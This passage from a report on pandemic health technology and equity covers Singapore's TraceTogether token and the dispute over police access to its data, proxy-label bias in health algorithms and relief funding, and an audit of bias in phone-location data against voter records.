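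It is unknown how much the tokens protected the people who relied on them. Chow and colleagues do not compare token users with app users, and the health ministry deleted the detailed records when it closed the programme. The deletion protected privacy but made a full subgroup audit impossible.

### The dispute over police access

Many Singaporeans distrusted the token before it existed. *COVID-19 apps in Singapore and Australia* reports that a petition against it gathered about 30,000 signatures in three days. It also reports that the policy researcher Carol Soon suggested that a citizens' panel deliberate on the use of personal data. Ministers instead promised that officials would use the data only for contact tracing.

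On 4 January 2021 the government said that police could use the data in criminal investigations, although the scheme's privacy statement had ruled out any use beyond contact tracing (Reuters, *Singapore COVID-19 contact-tracing data accessible to police*, 2021). Police had already used it in a murder investigation, according to *TraceTogether debacle shows Singapore needs better data protection* (Siew, 2021). Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said that when he made the promise he had forgotten about the Criminal Procedure Code, which gives police broad powers to obtain evidence. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) replied that openness from the start could have avoided the row, and asked why nobody in government had corrected him for months.

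In February the government brought in an urgent bill that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual assault. Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). The law clarified the limits but also confirmed that the original promise no longer held.

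The dispute barely affected enrolment. By 30 April 2021 about 92% of the population over the age of six had joined, and only 1,155 people had asked to leave, according to Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021). But people expected to need TraceTogether to enter public places, so enrolment is a poor measure of trust. Huang and colleagues scored the wording of people's concerns and found it most negative in January, when the news broke. Older women's comments had also become more negative as more of them enrolled. They worried about data breaches and pressure to adopt an unfamiliar technology.

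Sharing data after a positive test remained voluntary, so it may be a better sign of willingness than enrolment. Between August 2021 and February 2022, 93% of infected people had a registered app or token, but only 52% of those uploaded their data. That share was similar to the NHS app's, despite much higher enrolment. If contacts were as likely to be registered as cases were, the system could have searched for about 45% of contacts (0.93 × 0.52 × 0.93), rather than 87% if every registered case had uploaded. Distrust is only one possible reason for the low upload rate. Chow and colleagues suggest that people had tired of the pandemic and that officials were phoning fewer patients to encourage them to upload.

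### India's telephone line

India had far more people without smartphones and chose a cheaper alternative. On 1 May 2020, its Ministry of Home Affairs ordered employers to ensure that all staff used Aarogya Setu, the national contact-tracing app. Within a week, the government opened a toll-free version for basic phones and landlines. Callers rang 1921 and hung up, and an automated system called back to ask about symptoms in one of 11 languages, then sent advice by text message. On 17 May, the ministry relaxed the order, asking employers to make their best effort to ensure that staff with compatible phones used the app.

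Callers to the line did not need a smartphone, a data plan or the ability to read the questions, but they still had to read the reply. An ordinary phone call cannot record who was nearby, so callers got advice on their own symptoms but not the app's automatic warnings of exposure. Singapore's token kept that function, but few countries could afford it. At S$20 to S$40 each, tokens for 100 million people would cost S$2 billion to S$4 billion.

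### Whether co-design and cultural tailoring work

Plenty of guidance recommends co-design, but there is little evidence that it raises uptake and even less that it improves health. WHO's reviewers examined publications from 2015 to 2024 and concluded that the effect of co-design on health and inequality still needs robust research. They cite a systematic review of digital tools for socially disadvantaged groups that found no papers discussing user-centred design. They also cite a review of racial bias in clinical algorithms that found little or no information about involving anyone except doctors.

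Most of the favourable examples are descriptive. WHO reports that co-design with groups including older, homeless and migrant people supported inclusive and relevant mobile health services in Canada, but this does not show whether more people used the services or became healthier. The reviewers did not assess the quality of their sources, half of which were reports from outside academic journals, and most of the evidence came from rich countries.

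Cultural tailoring adapts an app's language, images and advice to a group's customs. Teke, Olawade and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Disparities*, recommend it after reviewing 38 studies of health apps among racially diverse groups. Their examples include an app that bases its dietary advice on Latino food and a mental health platform whose Hispanic and African American users reported high engagement. But engagement among existing users doesn't show whether tailoring attracted anyone who would otherwise have stayed away. Teke and colleagues did not formally assess the studies' quality, and acknowledge that they gave strong and weak studies roughly equal weight. The barrier the studies reported most often was lack of money, which tailoring does not remove.

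A randomised trial could settle much of this. Researchers would need to assign about 385 members of one group to the co-designed version and 385 to the standard one to detect a rise in uptake from 40% to 50%. They would need more people if they assigned whole districts instead of individuals, because neighbours tend to behave alike. Measuring an effect on illness would take a much larger trial.

### Formality, haste and the wrong diagnosis

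Critics of co-design say that consultation can be a formality, and TraceTogether's early history gives them some support. GovTech invited technology experts to take the token apart and suggest improvements, but only around the time the first tokens went out. Older people were surveyed after they had received theirs. This feedback could improve later versions, but it came too late to influence whether Singapore should have a token or who could see its data. Consultation that changes nothing is easier to expose when decision rights are written down and a list of changes is published. As a stronger remedy, WHO suggests that governments fund or approve only tools that meet standards for user involvement.

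Developers also have little time in an emergency. No developer could recruit eight groups and test several prototypes in the 13 days between the declaration of the pandemic and the release of the COVID Symptom Study app. But many tools took longer. Singapore's token arrived 100 days after its app, and the NHS app six months after the declaration. WHO cites research suggesting that testing prototypes with users can shorten development, presumably because it avoids later fixes. A health ministry could also recruit and pay a standing panel between epidemics and consult it within days when one starts, though there is little evidence on how well this works. If that is impossible, the ministry can release the app quickly but wait to make it compulsory until an alternative is available, as Singapore eventually did.

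Designers may also be solving the wrong problem. In *Framing Inequity in Health Technology*, Ferryman (2022) argues that people who attribute inequity to a "digital divide" look for missing devices and skills, and those who attribute it to "data bias" look for missing or misleading data. Both groups can overlook racialisation, the process by which societies create and maintain racial hierarchies. For example, New Jersey's guidelines for rationing ventilators relied partly on a score that includes creatinine, a blood measure that rises in kidney disease. Kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, partly because of racism and poverty, so the score gave them lower priority. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have changed that.

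Ferryman also questions whether people who don't use a tool always lack something. She cites research in which some African American and Latino patients were open to online records but feared the records would weaken their relationship with their doctor. Training in digital skills would not address that fear.

Singapore's migrant workers had tracing devices and still got worse treatment. From October 2020, the government and an industry group distributed more than 450,000 water-resistant tracing tokens to people living or working in dormitories and to workers in construction, shipyards and similar industries, according to the manpower ministry (MOM, 2020). In March 2021, the migrant workers' charity TWC2 (2021) reported that dormitory residents could go out for only three hours a week, although they had had almost no cases since late 2020. Officials could point to the outbreak that had spread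 through the crowded dormitories the year before as a reason for the limits. A count of who had a device would still have shown these workers as fully included.

British evidence on how ethnicity relates to attitudes towards pandemic technologies is mixed. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that ethnicity alone was not strongly linked to people's use of these technologies or comfort with them, and warned policymakers not to blame health inequalities on the attitudes of minority groups. Two years later, Mevsimler, writing for the same institute, concluded that trust in the technologies varied significantly between ethnic groups. Neither finding shows how fairly the services behind the apps treated people.

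Ferryman offers her approach as an addition to the other two, and it is harder to turn into a test than counting phones or missing records. She describes an advisory group of 300 Black women who worked on maternal health with several health systems and Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, but she reports no measured results. Her argument still affects what a co-design panel should be allowed to discuss. A panel that can only choose the wording and colours of a ventilator score cannot object to the creatinine measure or ask whether hospitals should use the score to ration ventilators at all.

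## Choosing what the algorithm should predict

A co-design panel that asks what a score is for also needs to know which label the model was trained to predict. Developers rarely have records of what they want to predict, such as who is ill or who needs help, so they train the model to predict a proxy they have data on. If the proxy captures less of one group's need than another's, the model will rank that group too low. More data of the same kind does not help, because the model only gets better at predicting the proxy.

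### How an accurate model can be biased

Suppose two groups need the same amount of care. Group A receives all the care it needs. Group B receives 70%, because its members live further from clinics and can't easily take time off work. Each unit of care costs one unit of money, and a hospital has complete records of what everyone's care cost. The hospital trains a model that predicts each person's cost perfectly, then offers extra help to everyone whose predicted cost is at least 8 units.

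Members of group A qualify when they need 8 units of care. A member of group B who needs 8 units receives only 5.6, so her score is 5.6. She qualifies only when she needs 8 ÷ 0.7, or about 11.4 units. In general, the level of need at which people qualify is the cut-off divided by the share of their need that the records capture.

Group B's 30% shortfall in care leads to a 45% shortfall in places because few people have very high needs. If the number of people above a given level of need halves with every 4-unit increase, 250 in every 1,000 members of group A qualify, compared with about 138 in every 1,000 members of group B.

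The usual checks would miss this fault because predicted cost equals actual cost in both groups. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can satisfy common definitions of fairness, including calibration, and still preserve a bias already in the recorded outcomes.

Removing group membership from the model's inputs may not help either. Past bills and procedures also reflect how much care a person received, so the model can still predict lower costs for group B. A model that used only diagnoses might be unable to tell the groups apart, and most of the bias could disappear. But this would work only if doctors diagnosed both groups equally well, and people who seldom see a doctor tend to have fewer recorded diagnoses.

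### The care-management algorithm

The best-known real case is the American care-management algorithm that Leslie cited in 2021, though it was not an epidemic tool. Hospitals used it to find patients with complex long-term illnesses for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs the next year. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

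Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained an algorithm's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the algorithm's inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict and the patients' later health. They compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Test results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

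Black and White patients with equal scores had nearly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the algorithm was predicting its label, cost, well. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency care and dialysis.

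Counting who got into the programme would not have revealed the bias. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 19.2% of those enrolled, but they were so much sicker that their share of places should have been even larger.

The size of the increase depends on the method. The study's most prominent figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures the gap, but a developer who changed the label would not necessarily get the same result. To test the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their label, and examined the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

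| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected by the new model accounted for less of the total cost, but almost as much of the avoidable cost. A programme meant to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost little by making the change.

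Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black, compared with the actual 19.2%.

The researchers then contacted the maker, which Bloomberg's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities* identifies as Optum. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company replaced the label with an index of health and cost and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include such improvements in a later version, but the study does not show whether hospitals received these changes.

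Ziad Obermeyer, the study's lead author, has since described limited progress. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), he told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that many developers still presented cost predictions as predictions of health needs. He added that the same fault harms poorer, rural and less-educated patients. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2025), he told a House committee that regulators should test whether a model predicts what its developer says it does, using new data that represent the whole population. He noted that many authorised devices came with little information on bias. In June 2026 he discussed the industry's progress in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the American health policy organisation KFF. Researchers were still re-auditing the care-management data that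 year.

Obermeyer has a stake in such testing, since he co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms. His test also leaves buyers to check that a model suits their purpose. A model honestly sold as predicting cost would pass, but a hospital could still misuse it to decide who needs help.

### Confirmed cases as a proxy for infections

In an epidemic, the most convenient label is usually a confirmed case. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 infections, but testing detects 40% of them in the first district and 20% in the second. Official figures therefore show 400 cases in the first and 200 in the second. A ministry that divides 60 nurses in proportion to cases sends 40 to the first district and 20 to the second, although both need 30. Each nurse then cares for 25 infected people in the first district and 50 in the second.

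If the ministry distributes test kits in the same way, the new data will seem to confirm its mistake. Suppose the extra kits detect another 300 infections, two thirds of them in the first district because it received two thirds of the kits. The totals are now 600 and 300, and the first district still appears to need twice as much help.

Detection can differ for many reasons. A test site may be hard to reach without a car, or people may avoid a test because they can't afford to isolate. Official testing rules, such as the UK's symptom list, also affect detection. Chang and colleagues showed that under-testing distorts models of individual risk too.

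A high share of positive tests can be a sign that infections are being missed. If the first district carried out 4,000 tests to find its original 400 cases and the second carried out 1,000 to find its 200, then 10% of tests were positive in the first and 20% in the second. The higher share suggests that the second district is missing more infections. It doesn't prove this, because a clinic that tests only people with severe symptoms will also get a high share of positives.

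Labels for severe illness have similar problems. A hospital might train a model to predict who will need intensive care, using records of who was admitted. When the unit is full, patients it turns away look in the data like patients who never needed a bed. If doctors turned away disabled patients more often, the model would learn to rate disabled patients as lower risk.

### Hospital revenue as a proxy for need

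In 2020, the US government used a financial proxy for need when it began distributing what became $178 billion in pandemic relief to hospitals and other care providers. *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* (Buxbaum, 2025) reports that nearly every hospital received a payment equal to 2% of its past net revenue. Although this was a simple formula rather than a trained model, using revenue to measure need creates the same bias as using cost to measure illness.

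Hospitals earn less when their patients receive less treatment or have insurance that pays less. *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits* (Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein, 2022) found that the tenth of hospitals with the highest share of Black patients earned less per patient day than all other hospitals. If two hospitals have equal numbers of equally sick COVID-19 patients, but one has past revenue of $200 million and the other $140 million, the formula pays the first $4 million and the second $2.8 million.

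In a September 2020 research letter in *JAMA*, Kakani, Chandra, Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined the payments. Counties with the highest share of Black residents received $506 per resident, compared with $380 in other counties, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). But among counties with the same funding, the disproportionately Black counties had more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial condition. The disparity was greatest among counties that received the most per resident, according to NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding*. Disproportionately Black counties received a third more money, but their needs were more than a third higher. If they also tested less, a comparison based on recorded cases would underestimate the shortfall.

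*Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021) covered 2,709 hospitals and found that those serving communities with a very high share of Black residents received meaningfully more. This is compatible with the *JAMA* letter, which also found higher payments but criticised them as too low for the need. The larger study also found that hospitals in communities with many Hispanic residents received less, as Fierce Healthcare reported, so a check limited to Black and White communities would have missed this disparity.

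The government also paid $21 billion to about 950 hospitals with many COVID-19 cases, an average of about $22 million each. A hospital could qualify by reporting at least 100 cases by 10 April 2020, or by meeting one of two later thresholds. Case counts reflect need better than revenue does, but a threshold can turn a small undercount into a large loss. A hospital that had treated 120 infected patients by 10 April but confirmed only 90 would have received nothing from the first round. *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US* (Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues, 2021) found that this money went disproportionately to hospitals with the most cases, but also to academic hospitals that had been wealthier before the pandemic.

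The effect on patients is unclear. Buxbaum compared 555 hospitals close to the cut-offs for extra relief, on either side. Those that qualified received about twice as much relief per bed and had higher profit margins and more cash on hand afterwards, but their spending and services did not detectably change. More money might have made a bigger difference to hospitals close to bankruptcy, but the study gives no direct evidence that the formula worsened anyone's care.

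There was also a reasonable argument for using revenue. Congress wanted to replace hospitals' lost income as well as cover the costs of the virus, and a hospital with higher revenue had more to lose. Revenue figures already existed, so payments could go out quickly. The government could have used revenue to divide the compensation for lost income and a measure of illness to divide the money for COVID-19 care.

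### How to choose a label

A developer should start by writing down the decision the tool will inform and the quantity that decision would ideally be based on. Suppose a health ministry has 500 pulse oximeters to lend to patients at home. Ideally, it would know how much an oximeter would improve each patient's chance of survival. No dataset contains that, and estimating it would require a trial. The ministry will probably assume that the patients at highest risk would benefit most, as the hospitals in the 2019 study did. Once the ministry has written this assumption down, a doctor can object that some patients are already so ill that they should be in hospital.

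The developer then lists the groups that are under-recorded in each possible label, by following a sick person from the first symptom to the database. That person must recognise the illness, reach a clinic, get a test and have the result reported under the right name, and some groups drop out more often at each stage. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends drawing a diagram of the causes behind the data, including unmeasured ones. For example, if the data don't include access to care, the developer still has to consider how it affects costs and how it differs by ethnicity.

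| Candidate label | Who is likely to be missing | Typical delay after infection |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed infection | People who cannot get a test or avoid one | Days |
| Hospital admission | People who live far away, fear the bill or fear the authorities | One to two weeks |
| Intensive care | Patients turned away when beds are full | One to three weeks |
| Death from the disease | People who die at home without a test | Several weeks |

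Next, the developer trains the same model on each candidate label and compares whom each version selects, as the 2019 study did. The choice of label matters little if every version selects much the same people, but if one group's share rises from 14% to 27%, the developer has to find out why. The comparison can't show which label is right, because every candidate may under-record the same group. Even the count of chronic conditions in the 2019 study depended on doctors having diagnosed them, which is one reason the laboratory results were valuable.

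An independent measure of infections can help to settle the question, and the best is usually a survey that tests a random sample of people whether or not they have symptoms. Suppose each of the two districts has 50,000 residents, so its 1,000 infections amount to 2% of the population. A survey of 2,000 people in each district would find about 40 infections, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points. That would usually be enough to distinguish equal infection rates from the two-to-one difference in the case counts. Forty infections are too few to train a model of individual risk, but they can show that confirmed cases are a poor label.

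People who distrust the government or work long shifts may be less likely to take part in a survey, and ordinary testing may miss the same people. The ministry should therefore publish response rates by group and offer tests at home or outside working hours.

### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy is acceptable if it captures the same share of need in every group. If both groups in the first example had received 70% of the care they needed, the model would have ranked everyone correctly, and the hospital could have lowered its cut-off to 5.6.

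Predicting the recorded quantity is also acceptable when the decision depends on it. Cost is the right thing to predict for an insurer's budget, and the number of people likely to come for a test is the right one for planning a laboratory's workload. Harm can follow if someone later reuses the forecast to decide which district needs more doctors.

Confirmed cases can also show a trend within one place even when they can't be compared between places. If detection in the second district stays at 20% and cases rise from 200 to 400, infections have doubled. But if the district opened a new test site that week, the rise could be due entirely to better detection.

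Early in an outbreak, the ideal label often does not exist. Deaths and long-term effects take weeks or months to appear, and hospitals need most of the tests for their patients. Surveys also work badly when infection is rare. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two infections, and finding 40 would take a sample of 40,000. A test that wrongly gives a positive result to 0.5% of uninfected people would also produce about ten false positives in the sample of 2,000.

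A ministry still has to act during those weeks. It can use confirmed cases to detect where the disease is spreading, but it does not have to use them to decide how much help each district gets. Until it has survey results or hospital data, it could allocate part of the help by population and by known risks such as age and crowded housing. In the earlier example, dividing the nurses by population alone would have sent 30 to each district, because the two populations are equal. The ministry should also set a date for reviewing the label, because a temporary formula can easily become permanent.

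## Auditing data that does not say whom it covers

A ministry that cannot wait for a survey can buy data on where people go. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used American source was SafeGraph, which collected locations from about 47 million mobile devices through apps whose users had agreed to tracking. It supplied hourly counts of visits to more than 6 million places, such as shops, schools and churches, and released much of this data free when the pandemic began. According to *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the counts to study social distancing, and California's governor and several cities, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, relied on them for COVID-19 policy.

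SafeGraph's counts do not include age, race or income, and the company did not disclose which apps supplied the data. Search counts and many health apps' records, including those of the NHS COVID-19 app, also lack these demographic details. Nobody can run an ordinary subgroup audit on such data, because it does not identify the subgroups to compare. An auditor can still measure coverage, the share of actual visits or people that a source captures, but needs an outside record of who was there.

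### Why the home neighbourhood is a poor guide

Without such a record, analysts usually guess. SafeGraph assigned each device to a home census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 residents, based on where the device spent most nights. The company then assumed that the device owners in each area had the same demographic mix as the residents. If half the residents were Black, it counted half the devices as belonging to Black people. It added up these estimates for the whole country and concluded that its data were "well-sampled across demographic categories".

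Suppose a neighbourhood has 500 Black and 500 White residents, and the data include 100 of their devices, 20 owned by Black residents and 80 by White residents. True coverage is 4% for Black residents and 16% for White residents. SafeGraph's method assigns 50 devices to each group and reports 10% for both. The method can detect that a mostly Black neighbourhood has fewer devices than a mostly White one, but it misses any difference in coverage between Black and White residents of the same neighbourhood.

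The method also assigns the wrong home to many night workers, and some block groups ended up with four times as many devices as residents. Checking one characteristic at a time can hide a gap. If the data miss both older people and non-white people, but the non-white population is younger, the two biases partly cancel in separate comparisons by age and race.

*Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) made the same assumption about neighbourhoods in examining SafeGraph's data for 2018 to 2022. In the median state in 2018, Black residents appeared over-represented by 8.8% and people over 65 under-represented by only 1%. Coston and colleagues checked data from the same year against real demographic records and got a less reassuring result.

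### An audit built on an election

An election provides the outside record that phone data lack. Coston and colleagues used North Carolina's files from the November 2018 general election, which show who voted in person on election day, at which polling place, and each voter's age and, usually, race.

They first matched polling places to SafeGraph's list of places. SafeGraph's matching service found a counterpart for 77.6% of them, but sometimes picked a neighbouring building. The team removed doubtful matches, precincts whose names they could not reconcile, and schools, where traffic varies too much from day to day. This left 558 polling places, or 20.8% of the total, with 539,607 voters. These voters closely resembled the full set of 1.58 million. Black voters made up 20% of the sample and 19% of the full set, and the average age was about 53 in both.

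People also visit churches and community centres for reasons other than voting. To remove this ordinary traffic, the team averaged each place's count on the days before and after the election and subtracted the result. Suppose SafeGraph recorded 12 devices at a church on Monday, 40 on election day and 8 on Wednesday. Ordinary traffic is (12 + 8) ÷ 2 = 10, so 30 devices count as voters. If the voter file lists 1,000 voters at that church, then

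coverage = (40 − 10) ÷ 1,000 = 3%.

Before looking for bias, the team checked whether the phone data reflected the election at all. They ranked polling places by extra devices and by actual voters and found a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 means the two orderings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. The data therefore showed the broad pattern but were unreliable for any single place. For example, polling places with 20 extra devices had between about 300 and 2,300 voters.

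The team then compared coverage with voters' age and race. Coverage had a rank correlation of −0.14 with the share of voters over 65 and −0.11 with the share who were not White. It was lowest at places where voters were older and more of them were not White.

The buildings might explain this pattern. If older people tend to vote in quiet fire stations and younger people in busy community centres, errors in estimating ordinary traffic could produce the same correlations. To check this, the team repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays in October and November 2018, using each day's phone traffic but the same election-day voters. A lasting difference between buildings should show up on those days too, but none gave a correlation as negative as election day's, for either age or race. If election day were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 41 chance (2.4%) of ranking lowest.

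When the team analysed age and race together, the result for age was just as strong. The result for race was slightly weaker. One ordinary weekday gave a result at least as extreme, which makes the probability 2 in 41, or 4.9%.

### From missing visits to misplaced masks

Correlations of −0.14 and −0.11 are weak, so a polling place's demographics are a poor predictor of its coverage. But the effect accumulates across hundreds of places. Coston and colleagues calculated what would happen if officials distributed a resource such as masks in proportion to phone traffic. They divided the 558 places into four groups, splitting at the median share of voters over 65 and the median share of non-white voters.

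| Polling places | Share of masks by phone data | Share by actual voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, more non-white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, more non-white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

The last column is the gap between the two shares, divided by the share based on actual voters. For older, more non-white places, (13 − 21) ÷ 21 gives −38%; the published −37% comes from unrounded shares. Out of 100,000 masks, these places would get about 13,000 instead of 21,000, while younger, whiter places would get about 33,000 instead of 25,000. Coverage was therefore about twice as high at the younger, whiter places (1.33 ÷ 0.63 = 2.1). The differences for the other two groups are small enough to be due to chance.

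Officials might use phone data to send mobile testing sites to the busiest places. Coston and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of voters over 65 pushed a place about five positions too low in a ranking by traffic measured from phones. With ten extra points, a place would fall almost 50 positions out of 558.

Even the allocation based on actual voters follows visits, which are only a proxy for need. COVID-19 is much deadlier in old age, so an allocation based on need would probably give older places a larger share than their visits alone would. Measured against need, the shortfall at older, more non-white places may have been larger than 37%.

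### How far the result applies

The audit measured places rather than individuals, so it doesn't prove that an older voter was less likely to appear in the data than a younger voter at the same polling place. Rural areas, for example, may have both older residents and worse phone reception, and either could explain the gap. An official choosing testing sites can act without knowing which, since the area would get too few either way, but someone trying to repair the data needs to know the cause, because improving rural coverage and adding older users are different remedies.

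The audit also covers only voters, so it leaves out undocumented migrants and other non-citizens. Voters are older and whiter than the general population, and Coston and colleagues think the gap among all residents could be larger. Some of the voters' races were guesses. When the Pew Research Center compared five commercial voter files, the files listed the correct race for 79% of people overall and 67% of African Americans.

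Comparing election day with ordinary weekdays can't rule out a problem specific to election day, such as some buildings closing to other visitors. The evidence also comes from one day in one state, 16 months before the pandemic. Li and colleagues note that few events draw a crowd whose demographics are recorded, which makes the method hard to repeat. A ministry could try it at vaccination centres if their appointment records include age and ethnicity.

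### Later audits

Bias in a data source can change quickly. Li and colleagues found that the share of Americans in SafeGraph's data varied between 4.5% and 14.5% over five years, and fell from 13.4% to 4.9% between May and July 2022 alone. By their neighbourhood-based measure, Black residents went from over-represented in 2018 to under-represented by 7.1% in 2022. An audit of 2018 data therefore can't establish how large the bias was in 2020 or is now. Researchers still use this data, now supplied by Advan, to study access to health care. *Bridging theory and behavior for healthcare accessibility modeling* warns that the data's thin coverage of poor and older people could make access in disadvantaged neighbourhoods look better than it is.

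A dataset can also include people but record them poorly. In *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025) counted how many location points each phone produced in the ten largest US cities in April 2019. In New York, a fifth of the users produced about 60% of the points. Analysts often delete users with few points, which could remove some groups more than others. Poorer areas and areas with more Black residents tended to produce less data, but the size of the gap varied widely between cities. In the areas with the most Black residents, the predicted shortfall reached 16.4% in Los Angeles but only 1.4% in San Jose. Areas with many graduates produced less data than average in New York and more in the other nine cities. Models of the bias often failed in cities they had not been trained on, so a correction developed in one city may not work in another.

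Two sources for the same country can also have different biases. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared two datasets with the 2020 census in 2,478 Mexican municipalities. Facebook's data covered 10 to 100 times as many people as data from Veraset, which combines data from many apps, and covered large and small municipalities about equally. The people in Veraset's data were concentrated in larger, wealthier and better-connected places. Neighbouring municipalities tended to have similar coverage, especially in Veraset's data, so an official who checks a municipality only against its neighbours could miss a gap that affects the whole region.

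*Bias in mobility datasets drives divergence in modeled outbreak dynamics* (Chin, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) examines how such differences affect forecasts in Bangladesh. The researchers simulated the same outbreak with travel data from three phone operators and from Meta, Facebook's owner, whose users were concentrated in richer, more urban districts. When the outbreak began in Dhaka, it reached 4 to 8 of the country's 64 districts within 30 days with Meta's data, but nearly all of them with one operator's data, except at the lowest infection rate tested. For outbreaks that began in either of the two largest cities, Meta's data gave the results furthest from the benchmark, which combined data from all three operators, and a simple formula based on population and distance came closer. The benchmark is also imperfect, because it covers about 100 million subscriptions in a country of 169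 million people.

Some suppliers make an audit impossible. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) compared one company's devices with the census in Boston and New York, but could not do the same for another company, Placer.ai, which releases no device-level records and keeps its method of correcting bias secret. A ministry that buys such data could require the supplier, by contract, to give an independent auditor access.

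### Reweighting and its limits

The standard correction is reweighting, which counts people from under-represented groups more than once. If a group makes up 20% of the population but 10% of the devices, each of its devices gets a weight of 2 (20 ÷ 10) and every other device a weight of 0.89 (80 ÷ 90). This works if the group's recorded members behave like its unrecorded ones and if the analyst knows which devices belong to the group, which is rarely the case with phone data. In the invented neighbourhood with 100 devices, Black and White residents appeared to have equal coverage under the home-based guess, so both would get the same weight and the fourfold gap would remain.

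Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, also corrected for how people spend their days. They used data from about 760,000 phones in Phoenix, Boston and New York from early 2020, and a national survey in which people keep a diary for 24 hours. Each phone's weight is the product of

- the number of residents divided by the number of phones;
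- the share of residents in the user's age and income group, divided by that group's share of phones;
- the share of that group whose diaries show the user's type of day, divided by the share of the group's phones that show it.

These weights reduced the mismatch between the phone data and the diaries by 9.7% on average, so most of it remained. The mismatch was 10.4% smaller than with age and income weights alone, which implies that those simpler weights had brought the data no closer to the diaries. The full weights still changed some results considerably, such as the estimated number of encounters at businesses in New York before the first lockdowns, which they raised by 24%. But Girardini and colleagues inferred age and income from the home area and did not weight by ethnicity. For Phoenix during the pandemic, they had diaries from only 51 people, too few to tell whether the improvement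 lasted.

A planner could also use the result of an audit to correct the data. In the North Carolina example, multiplying the phone-based share of the older, more non-white places by 1.6 (21 ÷ 13) would restore their proper share. Using that factor elsewhere would be risky, however, because bias varies so much between cities and years.

Weighting cannot correct for the absence of people who produce no data at all. *Complete Trip* (2026), which describes an American travel dataset, acknowledges this limit for people without smartphones. Young children are another example. *Comparing and integrating human mobility data sources for measles transmission modeling*, a study of Zambia, warns that leaving them out probably biases estimates of travel, which is a serious problem because measles often infects children. Planners need a survey or local knowledge to include such groups.

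### Demographic records that are late or missing

Medical records usually have a field for race or ethnicity, but it can stay empty for months. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied 5.3 million adults at American primary care practices whose race was eventually recorded in a national database. It was recorded late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for more than half, which is long enough for a wave of infection to rise and fall.

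Patients with late records were older and less healthy than the rest and made more visits, so leaving them out can distort an audit more than leaving out a random sample would. Suppose a group has 600 patients whose race is recorded early and 400 whose race is recorded late, and that diabetes affects 20% of the first set and 30% of the second. An early check finds a rate of 20%, but the group's true rate is 24%. If a second group's rate is 20% among early and late records alike, the early check misses a gap of four percentage points between the groups.

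To measure this effect, Gosciak and colleagues reconstructed an assessment of 1.8 million patients for the first quarter of 2018. Only 59% had their race recorded by the end of the quarter. The team calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group, then recalculated as the missing entries arrived. The first estimates were off by 2.15 percentage points on average, and nearly all were too low. For a common diabetes blood test, the first estimate for Hispanic patients was 5.6 points too low.

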